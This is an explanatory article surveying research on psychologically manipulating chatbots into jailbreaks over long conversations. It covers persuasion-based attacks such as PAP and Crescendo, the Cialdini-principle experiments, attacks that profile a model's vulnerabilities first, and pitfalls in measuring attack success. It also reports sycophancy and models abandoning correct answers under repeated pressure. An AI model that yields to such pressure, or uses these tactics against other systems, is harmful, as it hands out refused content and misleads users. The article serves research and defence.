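# Psychological manipulation of language models over long conversations: vulnerability profiles, evidence and defences

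## Safety training, conversations and how attacks are scored

A large language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment of a passage. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by training such a model to write one side of a conversation. They also train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapon-making instructions or help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a model to produce what this training should make it refuse. Some jailbreaks are gibberish found by a search algorithm. Others read like ordinary conversation and may use an appeal to expert authority or a series of small requests that each go slightly further than the last.

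Since about 2024, a line of research has treated conversational jailbreaks as applied psychology. Its most ambitious claim is that models differ in their weak points much as people do, so an attacker who first probes a model's reactions can choose the pressure that will work on it. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) calls such a pattern a "persuasive fingerprint". The more general term is "vulnerability profile", which means a description of the kinds of social pressure a given model yields to most. Profiling means estimating that profile from the model's answers.

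### What the model reads before it replies

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)

A model trained for chat still works this way. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, software converts the list of messages into one token sequence, with special markers showing where each speaker starts and stops. It then usually adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the sequence from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

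A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks that run over several turns, put the dependence on earlier turns in symbols. If q is the user's message at turn t, r the reply and H the history, then the model V draws its reply as

r_t ~ V( · | q_t, H_t−1)

and the pair (q_t, r_t) joins the history for the next turn. A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak attempt spread over two or more turns, and the history is what it works on.

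In an ordinary chat model, only the conversation history passes from one turn to the next, and the model's parameters stay fixed. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that the company's developer interface is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation with every request, and that the earlier "assistant" messages need not have come from Claude. OpenAI's *conversation state* likewise describes each text request as independent and stateless. Both companies can store a conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the stored text still goes back into the model as input. "Transcript" therefore has to cover everything the model receives, including text the user may never see. For instance, OpenAI's reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some can receive those steps again on later turns.

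*Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (Liu and Lin, 2025), which introduces a profile-first attack called Human-like Psychological Manipulation (HPM), describes a "stateful psychological attack surface". In a chat model, that state can only be a tendency that the transcript induces. Clearing the transcript removes it, and pasting the same transcript into a new session brings it back. If someone deletes a message that the model refused, the model continues as though the exchange had never happened. A person under pressure, by contrast, remembers the attempt and may grow wary of whoever made it.

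The tendency can still be strong, and researchers can find traces of it inside the network. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal representations of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt each emotion, then extracted the pattern of activity that went with it. Artificially strengthening a pattern changed the model's behaviour. Adding "hostile" while the model considered an activity made it less likely to choose that activity, and adding "blissful" made it more likely to. They found no evidence that the model holds an emotional state in persistent neural activity. The patterns followed the emotion relevant at each point in the text, and the model could keep track of a character's condition, including its own character's, by attending to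 earlier tokens. The state is therefore stored in the transcript, though it can measurably affect the next reply.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, mostly written by people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting a speech or a forum quarrel well requires some model of the person speaking, and that a pre-trained network can therefore simulate many characters. In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its parameters to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. In supervised fine-tuning, a common method, the model learns to imitate sample replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), another common method, people compare replies, and developers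 turn their preferences into a numerical reward and train the model to produce replies that score well.

The goal of training is usually stated as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless, a formulation from Anthropic's first paper on assistants in 2021. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, the company optimised for only helpfulness and harmlessness in its main RLHF paper a year later. Those two aims conflict when a request is dangerous, and training has to settle the conflict across situations that no developer could list in advance.

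Marks and colleagues describe the outcome of training as a persona, the character a model presents by default or when instructed. In their account, post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose behaviour includes refusing requests. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains. If it is roughly right, it gives one reason to expect social pressure to matter, because a conversation can make another character, or a more pliable Assistant, the more likely continuation. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that models trained on human dialogue absorb its patterns of influence and negotiation. Under either explanation, this kind of safety training makes refusal the likely reply to a harmful request in most conversations, but does not necessarily remove the model's ability to write a harmful reply. Companies can add separate safeguards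 around the model, including conversation-level monitors, which judge a message together with the conversation before it.

### The borrowed psychology

Psychologists use "compliance" to mean agreeing to a request, whether or not the person has changed their mind. Research on compliance, much of it associated with Robert Cialdini, describes techniques that make people more likely to agree, such as citing an authority, pointing to what others do, or granting a favour first. Another, the foot-in-the-door technique, is to get agreement to a small request before making a larger one. Researchers who study chatbots use these terms freely, but by "compliance" they mean only that the model supplied what the user asked for.

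The Five-Factor Model, or Big Five, comes from personality research and describes a person by five traits: openness (curiosity and taste for novelty), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (warmth and readiness to cooperate) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and distress). Questionnaires score each trait on a scale. Liu and Lin apply the five traits to models and suggest that attackers can exploit high agreeableness in particular. The scores may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person, because a model's answer to a questionnaire is also a continuation of a transcript.

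Two papers from 2024 started most of the work that follows. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) drew 40 persuasion techniques from the social sciences and trained a model to use each one to rewrite harmful requests as "persuasive adversarial prompts" (PAP). Every attempt was a single message in a fresh session, so the study tested persuasive wording but not conversation. Within ten trials, PAP succeeded on 92% to 94% of 50 harmful requests against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It never succeeded against two early Claude models in a shorter comparison with three trials. Zeng, Lin and colleagues guessed that a different training method might explain the gap but did not test the idea.

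In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft introduced Crescendo, an attack that opens with a harmless question near the forbidden topic and moves towards it in small steps, each building on what the model has just written. They compared it to the foot-in-the-door technique, which is similar in form but has a different explanation. Psychologists often explain the human effect by a wish to stay consistent with earlier behaviour, whereas Russinovich and colleagues point to a model's tendency to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text it produced itself. *THRD* (2026), a paper on defences, credits Crescendo with pioneering incremental escalation and lists several successors that add planning, branching searches or teams of attacking models.

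### What an attack success rate measures

Most experiments in this field involve a target model, which is the model under attack, and a judge model, which decides whether a reply counts as harmful. An attacker model often writes the attacking messages. The main result is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a reply judged harmful.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 48 of 80 requests. The rate is 60%, but the 80 requests stand in for a much larger set of requests someone might make, and a different 80 would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual estimate of this sampling error is

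√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/80) ≈ 0.055

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 71%. PAP and Crescendo were both tested on a set of only 50 requests, where a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. In a comparison of that size, a lead of five or ten points is weak evidence that one attack is better than another. The interval also accounts only for chance in the choice of requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, are more worried about errors that a larger sample would not reduce.

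An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how replies are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the replies in three ways. One attack, which translates requests into rarely used languages, succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. When a judge model assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing, the figure was 2.7%. The researchers examined the replies chosen for scoring on one of the models and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. A stricter-looking judge does not always give lower scores. For another attack, built on nested fiction, a trained classifier gave a success rate of zero, while the judge model gave 37.3%.

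Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two targets can make one look safer. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of successful attacks but also counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

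Safety training can also bias the judge. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 as attacker, as judge and as one of the targets. The judge sometimes acknowledged that a reply had completed the harmful task but did not mark it as a success because the reply broke safety rules, so they added a second judge to catch this. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that judge models' definitions of success did not always match the researchers' own, and that the researchers carried out five of the attacks by hand to be sure of them.

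### Counting the tries

The number of attempts affects the reported success rate as much as the judge does. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 10% and 24 tries, this is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. An attack that fails nine times out of ten can therefore be reported with a success rate above 90% if a single success is enough to count a request as broken.

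Real requests vary in difficulty, which reduces the effect of repeated tries. If half of the requests succeed on 20% of tries and the other half never do, the average success rate per try is still 10%, but 24 tries will produce at least one success for only about half of the requests.

Both founding papers report success rates that depend on repeated attempts. One PAP "trial" used up to 40 prompts, one for each technique, so ten trials allowed up to 400 prompts per request. Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4 was 56.2% when averaged over runs and 98% when one success in ten runs was enough. Each run could also delete refused messages from the target's transcript and rephrase them, up to ten times. The successes are still real, and the higher figure matters to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, but it is weak evidence of how persuasive any single message or conversation was.

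A fair test of a jailbreak gives the plain request the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2. With one reply each, none succeeded. With 100 replies each, their judge model found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. They suggest that safety training may suppress harmful replies without ruling them out, but they leave the question open. Chouldechova and colleagues revisited a larger published comparison, which had allowed each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries and the plain requests only one. When they gave the plain requests 50 tries on a small Llama 2 model, with the randomness of its replies set high, the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, under a slightly different judge. Some of the 83% may be nonsense that the judge counted as success, since very random settings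 tend to produce incoherent text.

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. Russinovich and colleagues ran one on a three-turn conversation that led Llama 2 towards a paragraph containing a swear word. The estimated chance that the model would comply with the last request was 99.9% with all three turns and 17.3% without the opening turn. This shows that an earlier turn can change the answer to a later one, but the example is a single mild request, and the researchers inferred compliance from the probable first word of the reply without judging finished text. For a method that profiles its target first, an informative ablation would keep the number of turns and tries fixed and replace the pressure chosen from the profile with pressure chosen at random.

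## Controlled experiments on persuading and pressuring chatbots

Attacks such as PAP and Crescendo change several things at once, including the wording, the number of tries and sometimes the number of turns. To test whether flattery works, a psychologist would compare two messages that differ only in the flattery. Researchers at Wharton Generative AI Labs, part of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, ran such experiments on chatbots in 2025 and 2026, with Cialdini as a co-author. A University of Arizona team applied blunter pressure, repeating one false statement to a model 50 times in one conversation.

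### Persuasion with a matched control

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that the study treats as a restricted drug. For each request, they wrote a pair of prompts for each of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (what others do) and unity (shared identity). One prompt in each pair used the principle, and the other, a matched control, was similar in length, tone and context but dropped or neutralised the principle. For authority, a famous AI developer vouched for the request in the first prompt, and someone who knew nothing about AI vouched for it in the control. The researchers ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations of request, principle and prompt version,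 or 28,000 in all. A judge model marked every reply as compliant or not.

GPT-4o mini complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasion conversations. The effect of persuasion is the difference between them:

P(complies | principle) − P(complies | matched control) = 72.0% − 33.3% = 38.7 points

Ranking the principles by success rate alone can put them in the wrong order. On the drug request, liking scored 99.6%, but its control scored 99.9%, so the praise added nothing. Social proof scored only 17.5%, but that was up from 1.0% in its control.

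A control also gives some protection against an inaccurate judge. If the judge correctly counts a share s of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, and both shares are the same for the two versions, the measured difference is (s − f) times the true one. A judge with s at 90% and f at 10% would shrink a true gap of 40 points to 32, but it could not produce a gap where none existed. The protection fails if the persuasive wording changes the style of the replies in a way that affects the judge.

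Compliance differed widely between the control prompts. GPT-4o mini complied 0.7% of the time with the commitment control, which was the drug request on its own. It complied 99.9% of the time with the liking control, which added a few friendly sentences to the same request but no praise for the model. That gap is about as large as the biggest persuasion effect in the study. Some controls may also have discouraged compliance. The authority control used an endorsement from someone ignorant of AI, so part of the authority effect could come from the control lowering compliance.

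The 28,000 conversations also came from only 28 scripted set-ups. Running each one a thousand times shows precisely how GPT-4o mini responds to that wording, but it is more like asking one person the same question a thousand times than asking a thousand people. Meincke and colleagues caution that their results apply to the versions of the principles they tested and do not show that one principle is more effective than another. When they tested three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell to 28 points. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others varied between requests. Using several wordings for each principle would help. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, which examines whether models follow improper hospital orders, describes a design with three paraphrases for each of six kinds of pressure, plus a condition without pressure.

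### The larger experiment of 2026

Wharton now labels the 2025 study preliminary. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), published in PNAS in May 2026, replaces it. The new study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. The researchers dropped the requests for insults and asked only about making controlled substances. They chose six substances from US government lists, one from each of six pharmacological categories, after running a pilot to exclude those that the models always or never helped with. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and version 500 times, which produced 126,000 conversations.

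Compliance rose from 35.3% in the control conversations to 51.3% with persuasion. It rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The pilot had selected requests on which the models wavered, so 35.3% is not the rate at which they give out drug recipes in general. The scoring also had a middle grade for replies that named some chemicals but left out quantities or temperatures. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes the headline rates as compliance "in some capacity", which suggests that they include these partial answers. The judge model's scores had a correlation of about 0.73 with those of two human raters, which is good but leaves room for disagreement over individual replies.

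Most of the persuasion in these experiments happens within a single message. In the 2025 experiment, reciprocity and scarcity used an earlier turn in both the persuasion and control versions, and the researchers kept the model's first reply the same in every conversation. Commitment used an earlier turn only in the persuasion version, where the model first granted a milder request of the same kind. In the published examples from 2026, commitment is again the only principle that adds a turn, and only in the persuasion version. It also had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. The other six principles raised compliance by an average of about 12 percentage points.

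The commitment result therefore has several possible causes. The model might be keeping to a position it has taken, as commitment theory predicts. It might be following the pattern of a transcript that already contains a full answer to a similar question. Or any earlier exchange might have had some effect. A control with a harmless first turn would test the last possibility. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) included one in its study of a different technique, in which someone makes a large request, is refused and then asks for something smaller. Jordan tested nine models with 60 questions, each asking for a critical opinion about a type of institution. The study compared responses to the small request in four conditions: alone, after a refused larger version, after a harmless question on the same topic, and after an unrelated refusal.

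The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 4 to 35 points. An earlier turn can therefore change compliance by itself, and the choice of control can reverse a finding. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 29.8% of the time when asked directly, 13.8% after refusing the larger request and 0.3% after the harmless question. Door-in-the-face therefore appears to lower compliance when compared with asking directly, but to raise it when compared with asking the harmless question first. If requests about drugs behave the same way, an earlier exchange alone cannot explain the commitment effect, but opinions about institutions are a very different kind of request.

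### One false statement, fifty times

The Arizona experiment tested models on facts rather than safety rules, so its failures are not jailbreaks, but it is relevant to them because the pressure comes from the conversation itself. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, and *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, from the obvious ("Cheese is green") to the more obscure, mostly by inverting well-known facts. Their software sent each statement to a model 50 times in a row, including the whole conversation so far with every new message. The seven models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Annotators who did not know which model had written a reply marked it as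 affirming or rejecting the statement. They also counted a reply as an affirmation if it rejected the statement but introduced another significant falsehood, so the rates somewhat overstate agreement with the user.

Each model gave 5,000 replies, and the share that were affirmations ranged from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (four replies) to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro had 3.1%, and the other four models stayed below 1.5%. By Hedrih's count, GPT-3.5 affirmed three of the 100 statements on the first prompt and 18 on the fiftieth. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports 96 rejections on the first prompt, which is nearly the same. On either count, the rise is too large to be due to chance. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations, so the models were somewhat more likely to affirm statements on subjects where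 they probably had less training text.

In some conversations, the model went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the statement, which the researchers call "reverberation". The ordinary randomness of a model's replies could produce much of this switching. If each reply had an independent chance p of affirming the statement, two successive replies would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). With p at 10%, that gives about nine switches over 50 replies. Comparing each conversation with 50 fresh sessions, each containing the statement once, would show how much of the switching depends on the earlier turns. Presenting the statement once, after 49 unrelated turns, would separate the effect of repetition from that of conversation length.

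A second experiment replaced plain repetition with 33 increasingly forceful messages, ending in insults. DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of its replies, but ScholarPeer reports that the annotators agreed least about this model because many of its answers were sarcastic. In *Study*, the university's own announcement, Kelley also attributes most of DeepSeek's apparent persuadability to sarcasm. The 22.2% figure is therefore poor evidence that argument changed the model's answers.

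In the third experiment, the researchers gave the mistaken replies from the first back to the same model in a new conversation. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of theirs. This fits the idea that the pressure comes from the transcript, since the models could produce the right answer without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four, but four cases are too few to show much about its ability to correct itself. It may also have been wrong about those statements from the start, in which case even the 0.08% figure overstates the effect of repetition.

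### Copied habit or changed request

Meincke and colleagues do not know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they think the most likely reason is imitation. People in human writing often defer to experts, return favours and treat their own group more leniently. A model trained to continue such writing learns that cues such as expertise, a past favour or a shared group often come before agreement. Training on human feedback then rewards polite and cooperative replies, which may strengthen the habit. If this is right, a cue can work even if it gives the model no reason to think the request is safer.

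Another explanation is that the added words change what the request appears to be. Whether a model should refuse depends partly on who seems to be asking and why, and a persuasive message often changes both. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when it came from a stranger in an imagined scene and 66% of the time when it came from "your sister". The researchers attribute the difference to the unity principle. But a stranger asking for a drug recipe is also more suspicious than a relative. Both versions cast the model as a chemistry student, so either might also read as fiction or coursework.

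The 2025 controls also favour reinterpretation. GPT-4o mini went from almost never answering the drug request to almost always answering it when friendly sentences surrounded the request, even without the praise meant to persuade it. The size of the effects is weaker evidence for the same explanation. Meincke and colleagues note that their 2025 effects were about ten times as large as is typical in social science. A model that had only picked up human habits would not obviously go from 0.7% to 100% compliance because of one small prior favour. However, human experiments average over many different people, while these repeated the same few prompts to one model, so we should expect more extreme percentages under either explanation.

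The two explanations overlap, because a model also learns from human writing how to guess what a request is for, but they make different predictions. Researchers could measure how harmful the model takes a request to be, with and without the persuasive cue, and compare that with whether it complies. If compliance rises while the assessment of harm stays the same, imitation is the better explanation. If the assessment changes along with compliance, the cue has probably changed how the model reads the request. Jordan cites work that found that the network encodes refusal and the assessment of harm separately, so researchers need not rely on the model's description of itself. A simpler test would state the requester's identity and purpose in every message, vary only the social cue, and repeat the comparison over many wordings.

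In an interview with Dolan, Meincke and Shapiro said that telling a model that a survey of people favoured compliance made it more likely to comply, whereas a survey of AIs had no effect. They gave no figures. The result looks like imitation, though a survey of people might also suggest that the information is socially acceptable, which would change how the request looks. If the cue worked only by showing what other models do, the survey of AIs should have been the more relevant one.

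Jordan's experiment comes closer to separating the explanations. The door-in-the-face technique is well established in people, so if models simply imitated people, it should work on most of them. It raised compliance on four Anthropic models, from 29.3% to 65.8% in the case of Claude Opus 5. It lowered compliance by 15 to 23 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger OpenAI and Google models, and made no clear difference on the remaining two. All of these models learned from large amounts of human text, so that text alone cannot explain why the technique raised compliance in some and lowered it in others. Later training could still have strengthened the tendency learned from that text in some models and reversed it in others.

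The content of the request mattered much more consistently. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the refusal disappeared in 263 cases. This shows that models respond strongly to what a message asks for, as the reinterpretation account requires. It does not show that flattery or an appeal to authority works through reinterpretation, because the rewriting changed the actual request and not just its appearance. Reinterpretation seems to me the better-supported explanation for the largest jumps from persuasion, while the smaller and more regular gains of 2026 could have either explanation.

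### Whether newer models yield less

The Wharton effect fell from about 39 points in 2025 to 16 in 2026, but the models, requests, wording and scoring all changed between the two experiments. A pilot in the 2025 study allows a closer comparison because it used the same set-up on GPT-4o, the larger version of GPT-4o mini. It tested 49 pairings of a request and a principle. GPT-4o complied every time without persuasion in 12 of them and never complied in 10. Across the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. That gain is much smaller than the one on GPT-4o mini, but the two models date from the same period, so the difference is better evidence about the effect of model size than of model age.

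Newer models also seem to recognise crude persuasion. Meincke and colleagues found remarks in the models' reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them, and Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance rates "plummet" when a model detects a tactic. In response, the researchers made their cues less conspicuous, so the 16-point gain reflects persuasion adapted to the newer models. The 2025 wording might have achieved less or even backfired.

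Kelley quotes Marvin Slepian, senior author of the Arizona study of factual pressure, as saying that three years of work had found "the same unfixed characteristics". The study's figures are more encouraging, since every later model affirmed far fewer repeated falsehoods than GPT-3.5. But all seven models are old by the standards of late 2026, and other tests still find that models often yield. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), which tests whether models accept valid corrections and resist misleading ones, reports that sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, was increasing in newer open-source models. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit with questions about films and novels. Claude resisted nudges best, while Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time.

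In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London released a report on climate information that included a test of 15 models. According to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026), the researchers disputed the models' correct answers, and all 15 models gave up a significant share of them, mostly at the first objection. The report names only two of the models and does not give results for each one, so readers cannot tell whether the newest did better.

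In Jordan's results, the door-in-the-face gain was 26 points on Claude Opus 4.5, 14 on the newer Opus 4.8 and 37 on Opus 5. This is little evidence of a steady decline with each release.

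## Whether a language model has a personality that can be measured

In Jordan's experiments, the same technique raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others. An attacker might profile a model to predict how it will respond, but profiling can only work if the model has stable tendencies that show up in its answers to a few questions. Researchers have mostly looked for these tendencies with personality questionnaires written for people.

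Their results are relevant to three separate claims: that a model's answers are consistent, that the answers predict what the model will do, and that a trait behind the answers causes the behaviour. An attacker choosing a form of pressure needs the answers to predict behaviour, but does not need to know the cause.

### Giving a questionnaire to a model

A personality questionnaire is a list of statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party". The respondent rates each one, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues used two questionnaires that score the Big Five traits, one with 300 items and one with 44. They sent each item in a separate prompt so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They took the rating to which the model assigned the highest probability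 as its answer, whereas other studies let the model write a reply and extract the number.

Most questionnaires include some reversed items. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. Before averaging, the researcher subtracts each reversed answer from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One common check is whether respondents who agree with one item about a trait also tend to agree with the others. If a test has k items and the average correlation between pairs of items is r, a standard measure called Cronbach's alpha is

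α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 3/3.7, or about 0.81, which most psychologists would accept. With an average correlation of 0.05, alpha falls to about 0.34.

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and one way to check is to see whether its scores predict behaviour. A test can have an alpha of 0.95 and still predict behaviour no better than chance. Suppose 100 models take an agreeableness test, and a later experiment identifies the 50 that give in to users most often. If that group includes 30 of the 50 high scorers and 20 of the 50 low scorers, the correlation is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Guessing a model's group from its test score would then be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

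### The evidence for measurable traits

Reliability and validity are calculated from many respondents' answers, and a model is only one respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore had each model answer as 1,250 simulated respondents, made by combining 50 short self-descriptions (mentioning things like hobbies and favourite foods) with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the scale.

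The study tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Models that had only been pre-trained answered unreliably. For one mid-sized PaLM model, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 depending on the trait, while the reliability measures for the version trained to follow instructions averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Scores on the two questionnaires agreed closely in the best models, with an average correlation of 0.90 for GPT-4o, but were unrelated in the pre-trained Llama 2 models. In the larger instruction-trained models, the scores were related to scores on other questionnaires much as they are in people. For example, simulated respondents with higher agreeableness scores reported less aggression.

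The researchers also compared the models' questionnaire scores with their writing. They had four models write social media posts as 2,250 simulated people, each assigned one of nine levels of a trait. Separate software then rated the personality expressed in the posts. Questionnaire scores and post ratings had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 with the same main conclusions.

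This is good evidence that a capable model can play a character consistently, but weaker evidence about the character it presents when nobody assigns one, which is what an attacker would normally be profiling. A prompt that describes someone as extremely anxious can produce both the anxious answers and the anxious posts. Changing the assigned level from lowest to highest moved the largest PaLM model's median score by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. In St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García says that models can change the personality they mimic "depending on the user".

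### Consistency without a trait

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave the same 300-item questionnaire to 56 models without assigning personas. They wanted to separate a model's trait from its response bias, a habit of choosing one end of the scale whatever the item says. Let F be a model's average answer to the forward items, R its average answer to the reversed items before any are flipped, and m the midpoint of the scale. The estimates are

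trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on forward agreeableness items and 3.8 on reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait estimate is 3.2, close to the middle, and its bias is one point towards agreement. A questionnaire with only forward items would score it at 4.2, or very agreeable, while one with only reversed items would score it at 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, or rather disagreeable.

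If traits account for most of the differences between respondents, those with high averages on the forward items should have low averages on the reversed items. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in a sample of 20,993 people, where the correlation between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. The researchers calculated that response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

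Response bias can also make a test look reliable. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, including choices between gambles. The models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on measures with few or no reversed items, but around zero or below on measures with an even balance of reversed and unreversed items. The high values would normally count as strong evidence of a trait, but here they came mostly from models favouring one end of the scale.

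Commercial models showed less bias than open ones but more than the average person, though the sample included only ten commercial models. Each model's bias was also stable, so models do have consistent answering habits. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports coherent and fairly stable profiles, with personality traits steadier than symptom scores, but acknowledges that common patterns in language could produce these profiles.

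These results are compatible with those of Serapio-García and colleagues. Telling a model to adopt a persona can change its trait scores substantially, but models with no assigned persona differ mainly in how they use the response scale. An attacker comparing two models' default scores could easily mistake that difference for a difference in personality.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

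*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questionnaires covered the Big Five and self-regulation, or control over one's own conduct. A card game measured risk-taking, a word-association test measured social bias, and factual questions with confidence ratings measured two aspects of honesty. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave each model a moral dilemma, then presented it again with a user's conflicting opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer to match.

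About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Chance would make about 5% significant at the usual threshold, so the answers probably had some relation to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction expected from research on people, close to the 50% that random guessing would give. An attacker who relied on human psychology would therefore have got the direction wrong about half the time. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

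The test may have been too hard, because broad personality traits predict specific actions weakly even in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20, and because Han and colleagues gave the questionnaires and the tasks in separate conversations. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a study of 11 models. They compared the Big Five with questions about a particular action in a particular setting, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in a game. They also ran each test with the questions and the task in the same conversation and in separate ones.

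The Big Five did not predict behaviour even within one conversation. Across the card game, sycophancy and honesty, the best trait had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07 with behaviour. The specific questions did much better, but the result depended on the task and on whether the earlier answers were still in the transcript:

| Behaviour | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation across separate conversations |
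|---|---:|---:|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Sycophancy is the behaviour closest to giving in to social pressure, and its link with the answers disappeared between conversations. The answers remained fairly similar between the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but the behaviour did not (−0.02). The figures for implicit bias were negative. When a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, it went on to make more stereotyped associations, so it is risky to take answers at face value.

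Across all tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link between separate conversations. A specific question can therefore predict behaviour for some models and tasks, but a result from one model may not apply to another.

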